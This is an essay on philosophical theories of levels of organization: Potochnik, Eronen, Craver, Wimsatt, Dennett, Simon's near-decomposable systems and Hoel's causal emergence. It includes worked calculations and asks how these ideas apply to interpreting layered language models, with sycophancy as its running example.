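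Philosophers have tried to define levels by composition, size, speed, mechanism or degree of abstraction. In *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels*, Potochnik (2021) argues that these criteria produce different orderings. For example, a small process can be slower than a large one. In an old water system, the solder in a single joint deforms very slowly, but the accumulated damage can make the entire system fail suddenly.

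None of these orderings produces levels by itself. An elephant contains a liver, and the liver contains cells. Potochnik calls this kind of series a nest. Composition gives us no way to compare one nest with another. A sodium ion can be part of an elephant or part of a glass of salt water. If its level depends on what it belongs to, the ion changes level when it moves from one to the other. If all sodium ions share a level whatever they belong to, something other than composition has to explain why.

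Potochnik concludes that people have mistaken a structure they impose on the world for one they find in it. The paper's argument is more cautious than its title, because Potochnik allows that "some bits of our world may turn out to be organized into levels" and mentions protein folding as a possible case. But Potochnik demands that scientists show this for each domain instead of assuming it.

### Eronen's dilemma

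By then, some philosophers had already replaced the universal ladder with a more modest idea. Carl Craver and William Bechtel defend levels of mechanisms, in which a mechanism is at a higher level than its working parts, and those parts may have working parts of their own. These levels exist only within a particular mechanism, so there is no need to decide whether a brain and a glacier are at the same level.

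*Levels of Organization* (Eronen, 2015) argues that even this version fails, because it gives no workable account of when two things are at the same level. Its example is the rod and cone cells in the retina, which respond to light. On Craver's account, something is a working part of a mechanism if changing it changes what the mechanism does, and changing what the mechanism does changes it. Two working parts are at the same level if neither is a part of the other, so rods and cones share a level.

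But a sodium channel, a tiny gate in the membrane of a rod, also counts as a working part of the retina, because blocking it changes the retina's response and shining light on the retina changes the channel. Neither the channel nor the cone is part of the other, so they share a level as well. If the rod is level with the cone and the cone is level with the channel, then the rod is level with a channel inside it, which contradicts the idea that parts are lower than wholes.

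Craver and Bechtel could avoid the contradiction by counting only direct parts. The rod would be a direct part of the retina's mechanism, and the channel would be a direct part of the rod's. But then identical sodium channels in a rod and in a cone would not be at the same level, since they belong to different cells.

Eronen separates composition from scale. A rod cell can cause a neighboring nerve cell to fire and can also cause the release of glutamate, a signaling molecule. Philosophers would usually say that glutamate is at a lower level than the nerve cell. Eronen says instead that it is smaller and acts faster, which is true even though glutamate is not part of the nerve cell. On this deflationary view, scientists can still use "level" as shorthand for size or composition, but the word adds nothing to those concepts.

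Eronen also found the phrase "cellular level" in fewer than 3.5 percent of about 16,500 articles in *The Journal of Neuroscience*. This is weaker evidence, since neuroscientists could rely on the idea without using the phrase.

### Craver's and Wimsatt's replies

Craver (2015), in *Levels*, accepts much of this and now holds that mechanistic levels can establish when two things are at different levels but provide no positive account of when they are at the same one. This avoids the dilemma, although Eronen doubts that an ordering should be called a set of levels if no two things in it are ever at the same level. This part of the dispute is largely verbal, since both philosophers agree that retinas contain rods, that rods contain channels, and that no single horizontal layer contains all the channels.

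Craver's broader reply is that "level" has several legitimate meanings, and that confusion comes from mixing them. For any use of the word, one should ask what is being ranked, what makes one item higher than another, and what, if anything, puts two items at the same level. The answers affect, for example, whether it makes sense to say that causes never cross levels. This is false if levels are sizes, since a 5-millimeter louse can attach itself to a 13-meter whale. It is plausible for the levels that David Marr distinguished, because a computer's hardware and the algorithm it runs are two descriptions of one system, and it is odd to say that the hardware causes the algorithm.

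In *Defending Levels* (2022), Craver calls this position "principled pluralism" and contrasts it with the attitude that anything goes. It is unclear how much the principles rule out. In *Mechanisms and Emergence* (2015), Craver also grants that one can draw a mechanism's boundaries in several equally correct ways, so it has no single correct number of levels. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that biologists identify mechanisms by their functions, so if functions depend on the observer's perspective, the levels do too. This is a good objection to anyone who wants a list of nature's mechanisms that is independent of human interests. It has less force once someone has asked a specific question, such as how the retina responds to light, because an experiment can then show whether sodium channels contribute.

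The philosopher William Wimsatt goes further in *The Ontology of Complex Systems* (1994), where he claims that physicists need the idea of levels as much as biologists and social scientists do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) explains, Wimsatt imagines a graph of how regular and predictable things are at each size, with levels as the peaks. Molecules would form a level if matter behaved more predictably at their size than at slightly larger or smaller ones.

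Wimsatt also expects levels to be robust, which means people can detect, measure or define them in many independent ways. This is the idea behind the test of agreement. When independent methods find the same units, a flaw in any one method matters less, and the units are less likely to be a product of one method.

Wimsatt does not expect to find such levels everywhere. Where the relations between parts and wholes become too complicated, scientists have to work from partial perspectives, such as the anatomy or the genetics of an organism. Where even these perspectives cannot be clearly separated, he calls the result a "causal thicket", and he places most of neurophysiology, psychology and social life in this category. His view makes it much harder to expect natural levels in a system that uses language, such as a language model.

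Craver points out that nobody has tested Wimsatt's claim about peaks of predictability, and that it is unclear how anyone would measure predictability. Things between the peaks might be hard to predict only for creatures with minds like ours. The peaks also support traditional levels less than they seem to. Eronen accepts that such peaks may exist, because a peak would be a fact about scale.

### Dennett's real patterns

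Predictability is also central to the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he asks when a pattern is really present in some data, and answers with a test from information theory. A pattern is real if some description of the data uses it and is shorter than a complete list of the data, even if nobody has found that description.

Dennett's example is a picture made of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of 90. Each row repeats ten black dots and then ten white ones, which produces five black bars, but random errors have changed some of the dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. The alternative is to state the rule and then identify the errors. If a share *p* of the dots is wrong, an efficient code needs about 900 × *H*(*p*) bits to identify them, where

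*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Suppose stating the rule takes 50 bits. With 1 percent of the dots wrong, the whole description takes about 123 bits. With 25 percent wrong, it takes about 780, still less than 900, so the bars are a real pattern even in a picture this noisy. With half the dots wrong, the description takes 950 bits, and the bars are no longer a real pattern in Dennett's sense.

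More than one pattern can pass this test. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a complicated rule that is wrong only 5 percent of the time. Brown might say that Jones's pattern is only an appearance. Jones can answer that the simple rule is quick to use, allows more bets, and makes just as much money. If either pattern were an illusion, the person relying on it would go broke.

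A richer example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off in steps. A cell with exactly three neighbors on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. This rule predicts every later state of the grid without error. People who watch the grid soon start talking about gliders, groups of five cells that seem to crawl diagonally, although no cell moves. Predictions about gliders are quicker but less reliable, since stray debris can destroy a glider.

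Gliders and similar objects in Conway's Game of Life can in principle be combined into a working computer. Dennett imagines one that fills about ten trillion cells and plays chess against itself. Someone who knows this can predict what the grid will do by working out a good chess move, instead of calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Cells, gliders, computer states and chess moves are all real patterns in the same grid. Dennett thinks that people's beliefs and desires are real in the same way.

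This is a problem for the view that only the lowest level is real, but it gives little support to the view that one level is privileged. Dennett's test is easy to pass, perhaps too easy, since any saving is enough. According to the blog Geometry Matters, the philosopher Millhouse argues for a stricter test, under which a pattern is less real the more complex an interpretation it requires. Without such a limit, one could find chess in almost any grid by using a translation rule so elaborate that the rule itself computed the moves.

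### From "no universal ladder" to "purely pragmatic"

Potochnik and McGill describe their quasi levels as "overtly interest relative and problem dependent". It is tempting to conclude that any choice of level is purely pragmatic. That does not follow, and the mistake is easiest to see in symbols. Let *F*(*L*, *s*, *q*) mean that the facts make *L* the best level for answering question *q* about system *s*. The case against the ladder supports

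¬∃*L* ∀*s* ∀*q* *F*(*L*, *s*, *q*): no level is best for every system and every question.

The purely pragmatic view is

∀*s* ∀*q* ¬∃*L* *F*(*L*, *s*, *q*): the facts never make any level best, even for one question about one system.

No key opens every door, but people do not get to choose which key opens a particular door.

In both the squirrel and oak example and the example of the beetle and its patches of food, a biologist chooses the question and the facts then determine the right unit. For masting, the right unit is the population because of how much a squirrel can eat, and a biologist who treated single squirrels as the unit would get the evolution of oaks wrong. Potochnik and McGill likewise write that the boundaries depend on how the causes under investigation behave, so their view is less pragmatic than the phrase "interest relative" suggests.

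Levels can also be specific to one system. Miller (2024), in *Looking for Levels*, compares levels to folders on a computer. A file may sit three folders deep on one machine and five on another, and it can be moved, but its depth at any moment is an objective fact. Geologists likewise identify layers of rock even though faults break them and erosion carries material from one to another. So Potochnik's ion could change level without making levels a matter of choice. But a privileged level must also be useful for explanation and prediction, and a file's depth reveals almost nothing about what the file does.

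Jones and Brown show that fixing the question does not always determine which description to use. Both want to predict the next dot, and neither method is better until someone specifies how much errors matter and how much time there is to calculate. This is the best argument for the pragmatic view, because it applies even when the system and the question are fixed. But it leaves a choice only among patterns that actually predict, since anyone who bets on a pattern that is not there will lose money whatever their purpose.

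### Which arguments apply to a network with layers

Engineers design a language model's architecture, so most of the counterexamples about composition do not apply to it. Every layer of a typical model has the same kinds of parts, and each neuron belongs to exactly one layer. The design also determines which parts are comparable, a question Potochnik could not settle for sodium ions. Two attention heads are comparable wherever they are in the model and whatever they do.

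The layers themselves, though, are not levels like those on biology's ladder, because layer 20 comes after layer 10 in the calculation and isn't made of pieces of it. Craver calls this arrangement levels of processing and distinguishes it from part and whole. Layers can also affect more than their neighbors, since the residual stream lets a late layer use what a much earlier one wrote.

The design also does not specify which parts matter for a given behavior, because training sets the weights. Eronen's dilemma applies here too. Suppose researchers look for the mechanism of false agreement by changing parts and watching the replies. An attention head may pass this test, and so may a small group of weights inside the head. The test shows that both contribute, but not which is the right unit.

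The objections about causes largely apply to trained models too. A single sentence in the system prompt can alter activations throughout the network, and compressing one weight matrix can change how the whole model behaves toward users. Smaller things also do not necessarily change faster than larger ones, since the network's output changes with every token while each weight stays fixed.

Sycophancy also resembles the camouflage of the leaf-like fish. Whether a reply is falsely agreeable depends on the user's opinion and the truth, as well as on the network. The same words can be flattery to one user and a fair judgment to another. A description of the network's parts might therefore explain how the model produced a sycophantic reply, but it could not by itself explain what makes the reply sycophantic.

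Wimsatt's and Dennett's ideas apply to neural networks unchanged, because they concern prediction and not what things consist of. By Wimsatt's standard, research on sycophancy has not yet found a robust level, since different methods have picked out different parts. Dennett's standard is easier to meet. "Eager to please" is a real pattern if it shortens the description of a model's replies, and an account of how certain attention heads carry the user's opinion can qualify in the same way. Researchers could confirm both patterns, but to choose one for a particular prediction, they would still have to compare their errors and the effort each requires.

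## Near-decomposable systems and Simon's building of rooms

The main objections to biology's ladder concern composition, but Herbert Simon based his account of levels on the strength of interactions. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls a system hierarchic if it consists of subsystems that have subsystems of their own, down to parts that the investigator treats as elementary. Simon admits that the stopping point is somewhat arbitrary, since an astronomer may treat a whole star as elementary. But the groups above that point can be a matter of fact. For example, an investigator can find the groups in a society by recording who talks to whom, even if the members of a group live far apart.

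A system is nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and weakly, but not negligibly, between groups. Such a system therefore passes the test of separation. Simon's theory also explains when a coarse description of the system is enough.

### The building

Simon imagines a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ greatly. Several days later, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

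Simon concludes from this that, in general, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. For example, a warm room slowly heats the room next door, and one thermometer per room is enough to predict by how much, because the prediction requires each room's average temperature but not the temperature of each cubicle.

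The smallest example has two rooms of two cubicles. Heat flows between any two cubicles in proportion to the difference in their temperatures. The coupling, which sets how fast it flows, is 1 within a room and *e* between every pair of cubicles in different rooms. If *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the temperatures in one room and *T*₃ and *T*₄ those in the other, then

d*T*₁/d*t* = (*T*₂ − *T*₁) + *e*(*T*₃ − *T*₁) + *e*(*T*₄ − *T*₁),

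and the other three equations have the same form. Let *g* be the gap between the two cubicles in a room, and *G* the gap between the two room averages. Subtracting and averaging the equations gives

d*g*/d*t* = −(2 + 2*e*)*g* and d*G*/d*t* = −4*eG*.

Both gaps therefore shrink exponentially, and with *e* = 0.01 the rates are 2.02 within rooms and 0.04 between them. Suppose one room starts at 30 and 10 degrees and the other at 20 and 0. The gap within each room is 20, and the gap between the averages is 10. By time 2, the gap within each room has fallen to 20 × exp(−4.04), or about 0.35, while the gap between the averages is still about 9.2. The four thermometers read roughly 19.8, 19.4, 10.6 and 10.2, so you could tell from the readings alone which cubicles share a room.

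With *e* = 0.5, the rates are 3 and 2, and the room stops being a useful unit. The table shows when each gap falls below 1 degree for several values of *e*.

| *e* | Rate within rooms | Rate between rooms | Gap within rooms falls below 1 degree | Gap between rooms falls below 1 degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.02 | 0.04 | at time 1.5 | at time 57.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 | at time 1.4 | at time 5.8 |
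| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | at time 1.0 | at time 1.2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | at time 0.7 | at time 0.6 |

Room temperatures are worth recording between the two times in each row, when they describe the cubicles well and still differ from each other. That period is long when *e* is 0.01 and very short when *e* is 0.5. The equation for the room averages still holds at 0.5 because the example is perfectly symmetrical, but by the time a room's average describes its cubicles well, the rooms hardly differ, so there is little left to predict. When *e* is 1, the walls insulate no better than the partitions, and any two cubicles would make an equally good "room".

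### What the couplings settle

In this example, the building's couplings determine the level of description. With *e* = 0.01, if an observer paired one cubicle from each room, the two cubicles would still differ by 9.2 degrees at time 2, whatever the observer's reasons for pairing them.

However, the room is the right unit only for questions about slow behavior. Someone in the 30-degree cubicle may want to know when it will cool to 25, and they can't work that out from the room's average, which starts at 20 and barely moves. The right unit also depends on how large a temperature difference within a room is acceptable. Someone who accepts 1 degree can switch to one thermometer per room at time 1.5, while someone who accepts only 0.1 degrees has to wait until about 2.6.

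Choosing a tolerance need not make the level of description arbitrary. In Simon's example from chemistry, the covalent bonds that hold atoms together in molecules typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, while hydrogen bonds, which can link one molecule to another, have about 10. In a substance with only these two kinds of bond, any cutoff between 10 and 80 picks out the same molecules, so chemists with quite different standards of precision would agree that the molecule is the unit.

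### The theorem behind the two propositions

Simon had proved the general result with his student Albert Ando. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) represented a nearly decomposable system as a set of independent subsystems combined with an aggregate system that has one variable for each subsystem. They wanted to know when economists can study part of an economy and ignore its weak links to the rest.

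*Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks* (Yu, Delvenne and colleagues, 2020) restates the theorem for a system that changes in steps. Let *x*(*t*) list the amount of something, such as heat, in each part at step *t*. A matrix *P* gives the share that moves from each part to every other part, so that *x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*)*P*. Let *P*′ be a similar matrix with no movement between groups. Ando and Simon proved that, for any tolerance *h*, there are a limit δ and a time *T* such that, if *P* differs from *P*′ by no more than δ, two simplifications are accurate to within *h*. Up to time *T*, one can treat the groups as separate. At all times, one can predict the total in each group from a small matrix with one row per group, and after *T* one can also recover the amount in each part as a fixed share of its group's total.

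This statement sets the tolerance first. The permitted coupling between groups depends on that tolerance and on what happens inside the groups, since a group that settles slowly needs weaker links to the outside. Simon writes that the number of nearly decomposable systems depends on "how good an approximation we insist upon". Very few imaginable systems would qualify under a strict standard, though he thinks nearly decomposable systems are common in nature.

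Meyer and Wessell (2010), in *Stochastic Data Clustering*, likewise give no fixed cutoff for calling a system nearly uncoupled. They measure the share of the total coupling that crosses between groups and compare it with the share under other groupings or in other systems. If we leave out each cubicle's link to itself, that share is about 2 percent when *e* is 0.01 and half when *e* is 0.5. Ando and Simon took the groups as known, but Meyer and Wessell infer them from the system's behavior by looking for parts whose values become nearly equal long before the whole system settles. One could find the rooms in Simon's building the same way.

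Separation and sufficiency are different properties, and they hold over different periods even in Simon's building, which best illustrates both. Shpak, Stadler and colleagues, in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, call a system decomposable when one can treat its groups separately, and aggregable when one can replace each group with a summary. With *e* = 0.01 and a tolerance of 1 degree, until about time 1.5 the building is decomposable but not aggregable, because to describe one room, one can ignore the other but needs every thermometer. From then until about 5.6, the building is both. After that, each room has changed the other's average by more than a degree, so one has to include the other room, but only its average.

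### Systems without one clean division

The theorem requires that every group settle internally before any group has much effect on the others, and that each part belong to exactly one group. Yu and colleagues see little reason to expect a large and varied network to meet this condition on its own.

They propose judging each group separately, using a walker that moves at random along the network's links. A group scores well at time *t* if a walker that started inside it has probably not left by then, and if the walker's position no longer depends on where it started. In an artificial network of 256 nodes, with groups of 16 inside groups of 64, the best group around a node was the node alone at first, then its group of 16, then its group of 64, and finally the whole network as *t* increased. In less regular networks, one group tends to stay the best over a range of times before a larger one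 replaces it. These ranges resemble Wiens's domains of scale, with duration in place of distance. A system can thus have several privileged levels, each for its own range of durations. The theory does not rank one of them above the rest, which measures of causal power are meant to do.

Groups can also overlap. When Yu and colleagues applied the method to a network of word associations, the word "nature" belonged to five groups, and some words belonged to none.

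A wrong grouping has measurable consequences. Yu and colleagues simulated a standard model of a power grid made of three similar regions with a few links between them, then replaced one group of nodes with a single summary state. The simplified simulation matched the full one much better when the group was one of the three regions than when its boundary was arbitrary.

Whether a system has groups can depend on the process that changes it. Shpak and colleagues studied populations that evolve from one genotype to another. If genes change only by rare mutations, a population can settle around one successful genotype long before it reaches the next, and the theorem's condition holds in a wide range of cases. Recombination, which mixes the genes of two parents, makes the condition hard to satisfy, even though the possible genotypes are the same.

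The philosopher Paul Cilliers, in an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, calls near-decomposability a little optimistic. He argues that the links between groups are nonlinear, which makes their effects hard to predict. The theorem covers linear systems, where a weak link always has a weak immediate effect. In a real building, a weak link might have a large effect, for example if slight warming from the next room sets off the sprinklers.

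### The watchmakers

Simon also gives a reason to expect evolved systems to be hierarchical. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them by phone. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, combines ten of those into a larger subassembly, and combines ten of the larger ones into a watch. When interrupted, Hora loses only the unfinished subassembly.

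Suppose the chance of an interruption is *p* = 0.01 for each part added. Tempus finishes a watch without interruption with probability 0.99^1000, or about 44 times in a million attempts. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but each succeeds with probability 0.99^10, or about 90 percent. Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long. An exact calculation gives a smaller ratio. The expected number of parts that a watchmaker has to place to complete an assembly of *n* parts is

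((1 − *p*)^(−*n*) − 1) / *p*,

which is about 2.3 million for Tempus's watch and about 1,200 for all of Hora's assemblies together. The ratio is then about 2,000, and the argument is just as good.

Simon concludes that complex forms evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms. Among possible complex forms, hierarchies "are the ones that have the time to evolve". If he is right, an evolved system's levels result from its history and exist whether or not anyone studies it.

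The argument assumes that the stable stages survive as separate parts, which does not always happen. A village can grow into a city through stages that each work well, without the original village surviving as a distinct district.

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen (2013), in *Evolution and modularity*, describe a case in which selection produced no clear subassemblies. They evolved programs for a simulated robot that collects cans on a grid of 100 squares. Each program had 243 rules, one for every combination of things the robot could see in its own square and the four beside it. Each new generation came from the most successful programs of the previous one, with some mixing between programs and some random changes. The best evolved programs eventually scored 480 points, while a program written by a person scored 440.

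The robot had no memory, but it had evolved to sometimes leave a can in place as a marker while it collected others nearby. This trick depended on many rules that also affected how the robot moved along the walls, so changing one rule altered the value of others. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen call this a "flat hierarchy", with little organization at levels between the single rules and the whole strategy. They think it arose because selection could use every rule for every task. The strategy was also so fragile that a few extra walls ruined the robot's score.

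### Does gradient descent need subassemblies?

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the network's error, then adjusts all the weights at once to reduce it. Tempus's problem does not arise here, because if training stops halfway, the weights stay as they are and training can resume later. A network made of separate modules would therefore not have Hora's advantage.

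Another of Simon's examples is closer to gradient descent. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and a thief who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs only about 500. The gradient works somewhat like a click for every weight. But each dial clicks at the same setting whatever the others show, while the best change to one weight in a network depends on the current values of the others. Gradient descent therefore gets quick feedback without independent parts, so the watchmaker argument is no reason to expect a trained network to be nearly decomposable.

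Training sometimes passes through something like intermediate forms. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes networks that start with very small weights and learn increasingly complex functions in phases. Their error stays level for long periods, then drops sharply. On each plateau the network is near a saddle point, where the gradient almost vanishes although lower error is possible. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) works out the timing for a very simple kind of network. If ρ is the size of the initial weights, the network stays near each saddle for a time proportional to log(1/ρ), then moves to the next comparatively quickly. Each move adds one component of the target function, starting with the strongest.

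Researchers have also seen several plateaus in deeper networks, according to *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025). But *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* says that a proof covering all of training in such networks is an open problem. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, can also learn in stages. In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025), a model had to work out which of eight "stones" a series of steps led to. It first learned to limit its answers to those eight, then to the three or four within reach, and finally to the right one.

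Whether learning in stages helps depends partly on the data. In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) studied functions whose complicated terms build on simpler ones. An example is *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, where each variable is 1 or −1. A network that has learned *x*₁ has reduced its error and can use the result to learn *x*₁*x*₂. If the function were only *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, learning *x*₁ would not reduce the error. Abbe and colleagues proved that a form of layer-by-layer training learns such staircases efficiently by combining simpler features into more complex ones.

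However, later training can change what a network learned at an earlier stage, whereas Hora's subassemblies stay the same when he attaches them to a watch. In *Backward Feature Correction*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) trained only the first layer of an image-recognition network until it stopped improving. When they then trained all the layers together, the first layer's features improved again. They argue that training an early layer alone fits it to complicated patterns that it cannot represent properly, which distorts its simpler features. The distortion goes away once later layers handle those patterns.

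These results give some reason to expect complex features to build on simpler ones, but not to expect groups of features that interact weakly. Such groups may form for other reasons, and researchers have found this kind of separation in some networks. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes training that penalizes long connections and can produce clusters. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) report separate functions in networks whose individual neurons each serve several functions.

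### Hierarchy in the system or in the observer

Simon raises a difficulty for his own theory. Complex systems without a hierarchy, he writes, "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding", because predicting them would require keeping track of too many details at once. If so, people may find hierarchies everywhere because they fail to notice or understand anything else.

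Simon describes how people draw a face. They start with the outline, then add the eyes, nose and mouth, and then the details of each. This kind of description has no place for relations between a detail of one feature and a detail of another, so an untrained artist tends to lose them. A description of a network in terms of modules could likewise omit the links between modules and still look complete.

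Simon leaves the question partly open, but thinks the watchmaker argument gives at least half the answer, because it is a reason to believe that the world really is hierarchic. That reason is missing for networks trained by gradient descent, so his worry is more serious for them than for organisms. The usual research method adds to the worry. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says the field aims to decompose a network and study its parts in isolation, but also argues that networks do not naturally decompose into neurons, attention heads or layers. Researchers who look only for separable parts will report the ones they find, and may learn little about the rest of the network.

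Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen think Simon's conjecture is hasty, because they had no trouble noticing their robot and describing it as a system. But noticing a system is easier than understanding it, and they could not predict how changing a single rule would affect the robot's strategy. They suggest that a person working with a computer may understand systems that a person alone cannot.

Researchers can at least test a proposed hierarchy directly in a neural network. They have every weight, so they can replace a supposed module with a summary of it, run the network, and measure how much the output changes, much as Yu and colleagues did with the power grid. A large change would show that the hierarchy is partly imaginary. The test would not reveal a better description, and a small change would support the hierarchy only for the kinds of input the researchers tried.

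### Time and coupling inside a language model

Simon warned that analogies between different kinds of systems can mislead, and the ecologist Levin, in *The Architect of Complexity*, praises him for finding similarities that go well beyond metaphor. For Simon's theory to apply to a language model as more than a metaphor, something in the model must correspond to time and something else to coupling.

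Within the calculation for one token, depth can stand for time. If *h*ₗ is the list of values in the residual stream at layer *l*, the next layer computes

*h*ₗ₊₁ = *h*ₗ + *f*ₗ(*h*ₗ),

where *f*ₗ is what that layer's heads and neurons add. The coupling from value *i* to value *j* is then the amount by which a slight change in *i* at one layer alters *j* at the next, or ∂*h*ₗ₊₁,ⱼ/∂*h*ₗ,ᵢ. The stream would be nearly decomposable if these numbers were large within groups of values and small between them.

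A model differs from the building in important ways. The theorem assumes the same matrix at every step, but each layer has its own weights, and the couplings also change with the input. The groups may therefore change from layer to layer, and Vennemeyer and colleagues' directions for true and false agreement separate only in some layers. The calculation may also end after too few layers for long-run behavior to appear. Finally, all the heads and MLPs share the residual stream. Simon met a similar problem in economics, where he had to make an exception for consumer spending because it has strong links to most industries.

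For questions about a whole conversation, the natural unit of time is the token. This choice fits the theorem more closely in one respect, because the model uses the same weights at every token. The word being written changes constantly, while the user's stated opinion and the tone of the exchange may last for pages. A slowly changing quantity could summarize the model's state as temperature summarizes a room's, and "eager to please" might be a good summary for the same reason. To test this, researchers could briefly alter the activations and count how many tokens pass before the effect fades. But attention connects distant tokens directly, so a single "Are you sure?" may change the model's behavior at once.

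When we ask how further training would change a model's dispositions, we measure time in training steps. Two weights are then strongly coupled if changing one greatly alters the gradient for the other. This effect is measured by ∂²*L*/∂*w*ᵢ∂*w*ⱼ, where *L* is the error. The improvement Allen-Zhu and Li saw in the first layer implies considerable coupling of this kind between layers. Two parts of a model might therefore operate almost independently during a conversation and still change together in training.

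Researchers also have to decide which quantities to group, whichever clock they use. Simon's building is already divided into cubicles, but a feature can be any direction in activation space, and this freedom makes separation easier to find. In the two-room example, the temperature difference within each room, the difference between the rooms and the average temperature of the building all change independently for every value of *e*, even when *e* is 1 and there are effectively no rooms. Yu and colleagues note that such combinations are generally hard to interpret because they mix all the original parts. Directions that do not affect one another at a single layer are therefore weak evidence of a natural unit, unless they stay separate across layers and inputs.

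## Causal emergence and the scale with the most causal power

A nearly decomposable system can have several good groupings, each suited to a different range of durations, and Simon's theory does not rank them. In *When the map is better than the territory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2016) proposed scoring every description of a system by how sharply causes determine effects in it, and taking the one with the highest score as the best causal model. Hoel suggests that if a brain has such a privileged scale, experimenters should concentrate on it.

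Hoel uses the term "causal emergence" for cases where a coarse description scores higher on causal power than a finer one. The fine states still determine the coarse ones. His surprising claim is that a summary can be more informative about causes than the full account, even though it leaves information out.

### Effective information

Hoel's score is effective information, a measure that Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns introduced in 2003. An experimenter sets the system to each of its *n* states with equal probability, lets it take one step, and calculates how many bits of information the new state gives about the starting state. For a light switch and its bulb, effective information is 1 bit if the switch always works, but only 0.61 bits if the bulb fails to light 20 percent of the time when the switch is up. For a dial with 256 settings that each produce a different brightness, it is 8 bits.

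Let *p*ᵢⱼ be the probability that state *i* leads to state *j*, and let *q*ⱼ be the average of *p*ᵢⱼ over all the states *i*. Then

EI = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ log₂(*p*ᵢⱼ / *q*ⱼ).

Hoel splits this into two factors:

EI = log₂ *n* × (determinism − degeneracy).

Determinism is 1 when each state has only one possible successor, and 0 when the next state is completely random. Degeneracy is 1 when every state leads to the same successor, and 0 when the successors are spread evenly over all the states. A coarse description has fewer states, which lowers the first factor. It can have more causal power than the detailed description only if grouping the states removes enough noise or overlap to raise the second factor.

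The experimenter sets the system's states instead of only observing them because a switch has causal power over a bulb even when nobody touches it. The measure suits dispositions for the same reason, since a system can have a disposition without exercising it.

### Eight states or two

Hoel's simplest example is a system with eight states. From any of states 1 to 7, the system moves to one of those seven at random, each with probability 1/7. From state 8, it stays there.

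Suppose an experimenter sets the eight states with equal probability. If the next state is 8, the experimenter must have chosen state 8, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. Any other next state only rules out state 8, which gives log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. The next state is 8 with probability 1/8 and some other state with probability 7/8, so the average is about 0.54 bits.

We can group states 1 to 7 as A and call state 8 B. Each then always leads to itself. If the experimenter sets A and B with equal probability, the choice can always be inferred from the next state, so the score is 1 bit. The gap between the fine and coarse scores widens in larger systems. With 999 states moving at random and one staying put, the fine description scores about 0.01 bits and the coarse one still scores 1.

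Causal emergence does not require randomness. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses a version in which states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1. The fine description again scores about 0.54 bits, this time because seven causes share one effect.

### The objection about intervention probabilities

Aaronson's June 2017 post is also the best-known criticism of the theory. He calls the gain a "normalization issue". The two scores come from different experiments, because equal chances for A and B give state 8 a chance of 1/2 and each of the other seven states a chance of 1/14, while the fine description was scored with a chance of 1/8 for every state.

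The table shows what happens when both descriptions face the same experiment.

| Chance of setting state 8 | Chance of setting each other state | Information in the fine description | Information in the coarse description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1/8 | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 1/2 | 1/14 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the fine score in the first row with the coarse score in the second. Within each row, the fine and coarse scores are equal, so the whole gain comes from the choice of interventions. Aaronson's point holds in general, because anyone who knows the fine state can work out the coarse one. Under a single set of probabilities, the coarse description can therefore never carry more information than the fine one.

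*Causal Emergence* (2022, *Philosophies*) makes a related objection. It traces the theory's problems to Hoel's averaging and to a uniform distribution that is "extraneous to the system under investigation". It also argues that coarse interventions can be ambiguous. In the eight-state example, "set the system to A" is unambiguous because all seven states in A behave alike. But if state 7 led to state 8 instead, the effect of setting the system to A would depend on which of the seven states the experimenter used, and averaging over them would hide this.

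The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) points out that averaging can also make a coarse model's predictions wrong over time. Suppose state *a* leads to *b*, *b* leads to *c*, and *c* stays put, and a modeler lumps *a* and *b* together. Averaging the two gives a 1/2 chance of leaving the lump at each step, so the coarse model implies a 1/4 chance of still being in it after two steps. The true chance is zero. Such a description fails the test of sufficiency however high it scores. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), Hoel's original procedure did not penalize this kind of error, and later researchers added a requirement that the coarse states predict the fine ones to a set accuracy.

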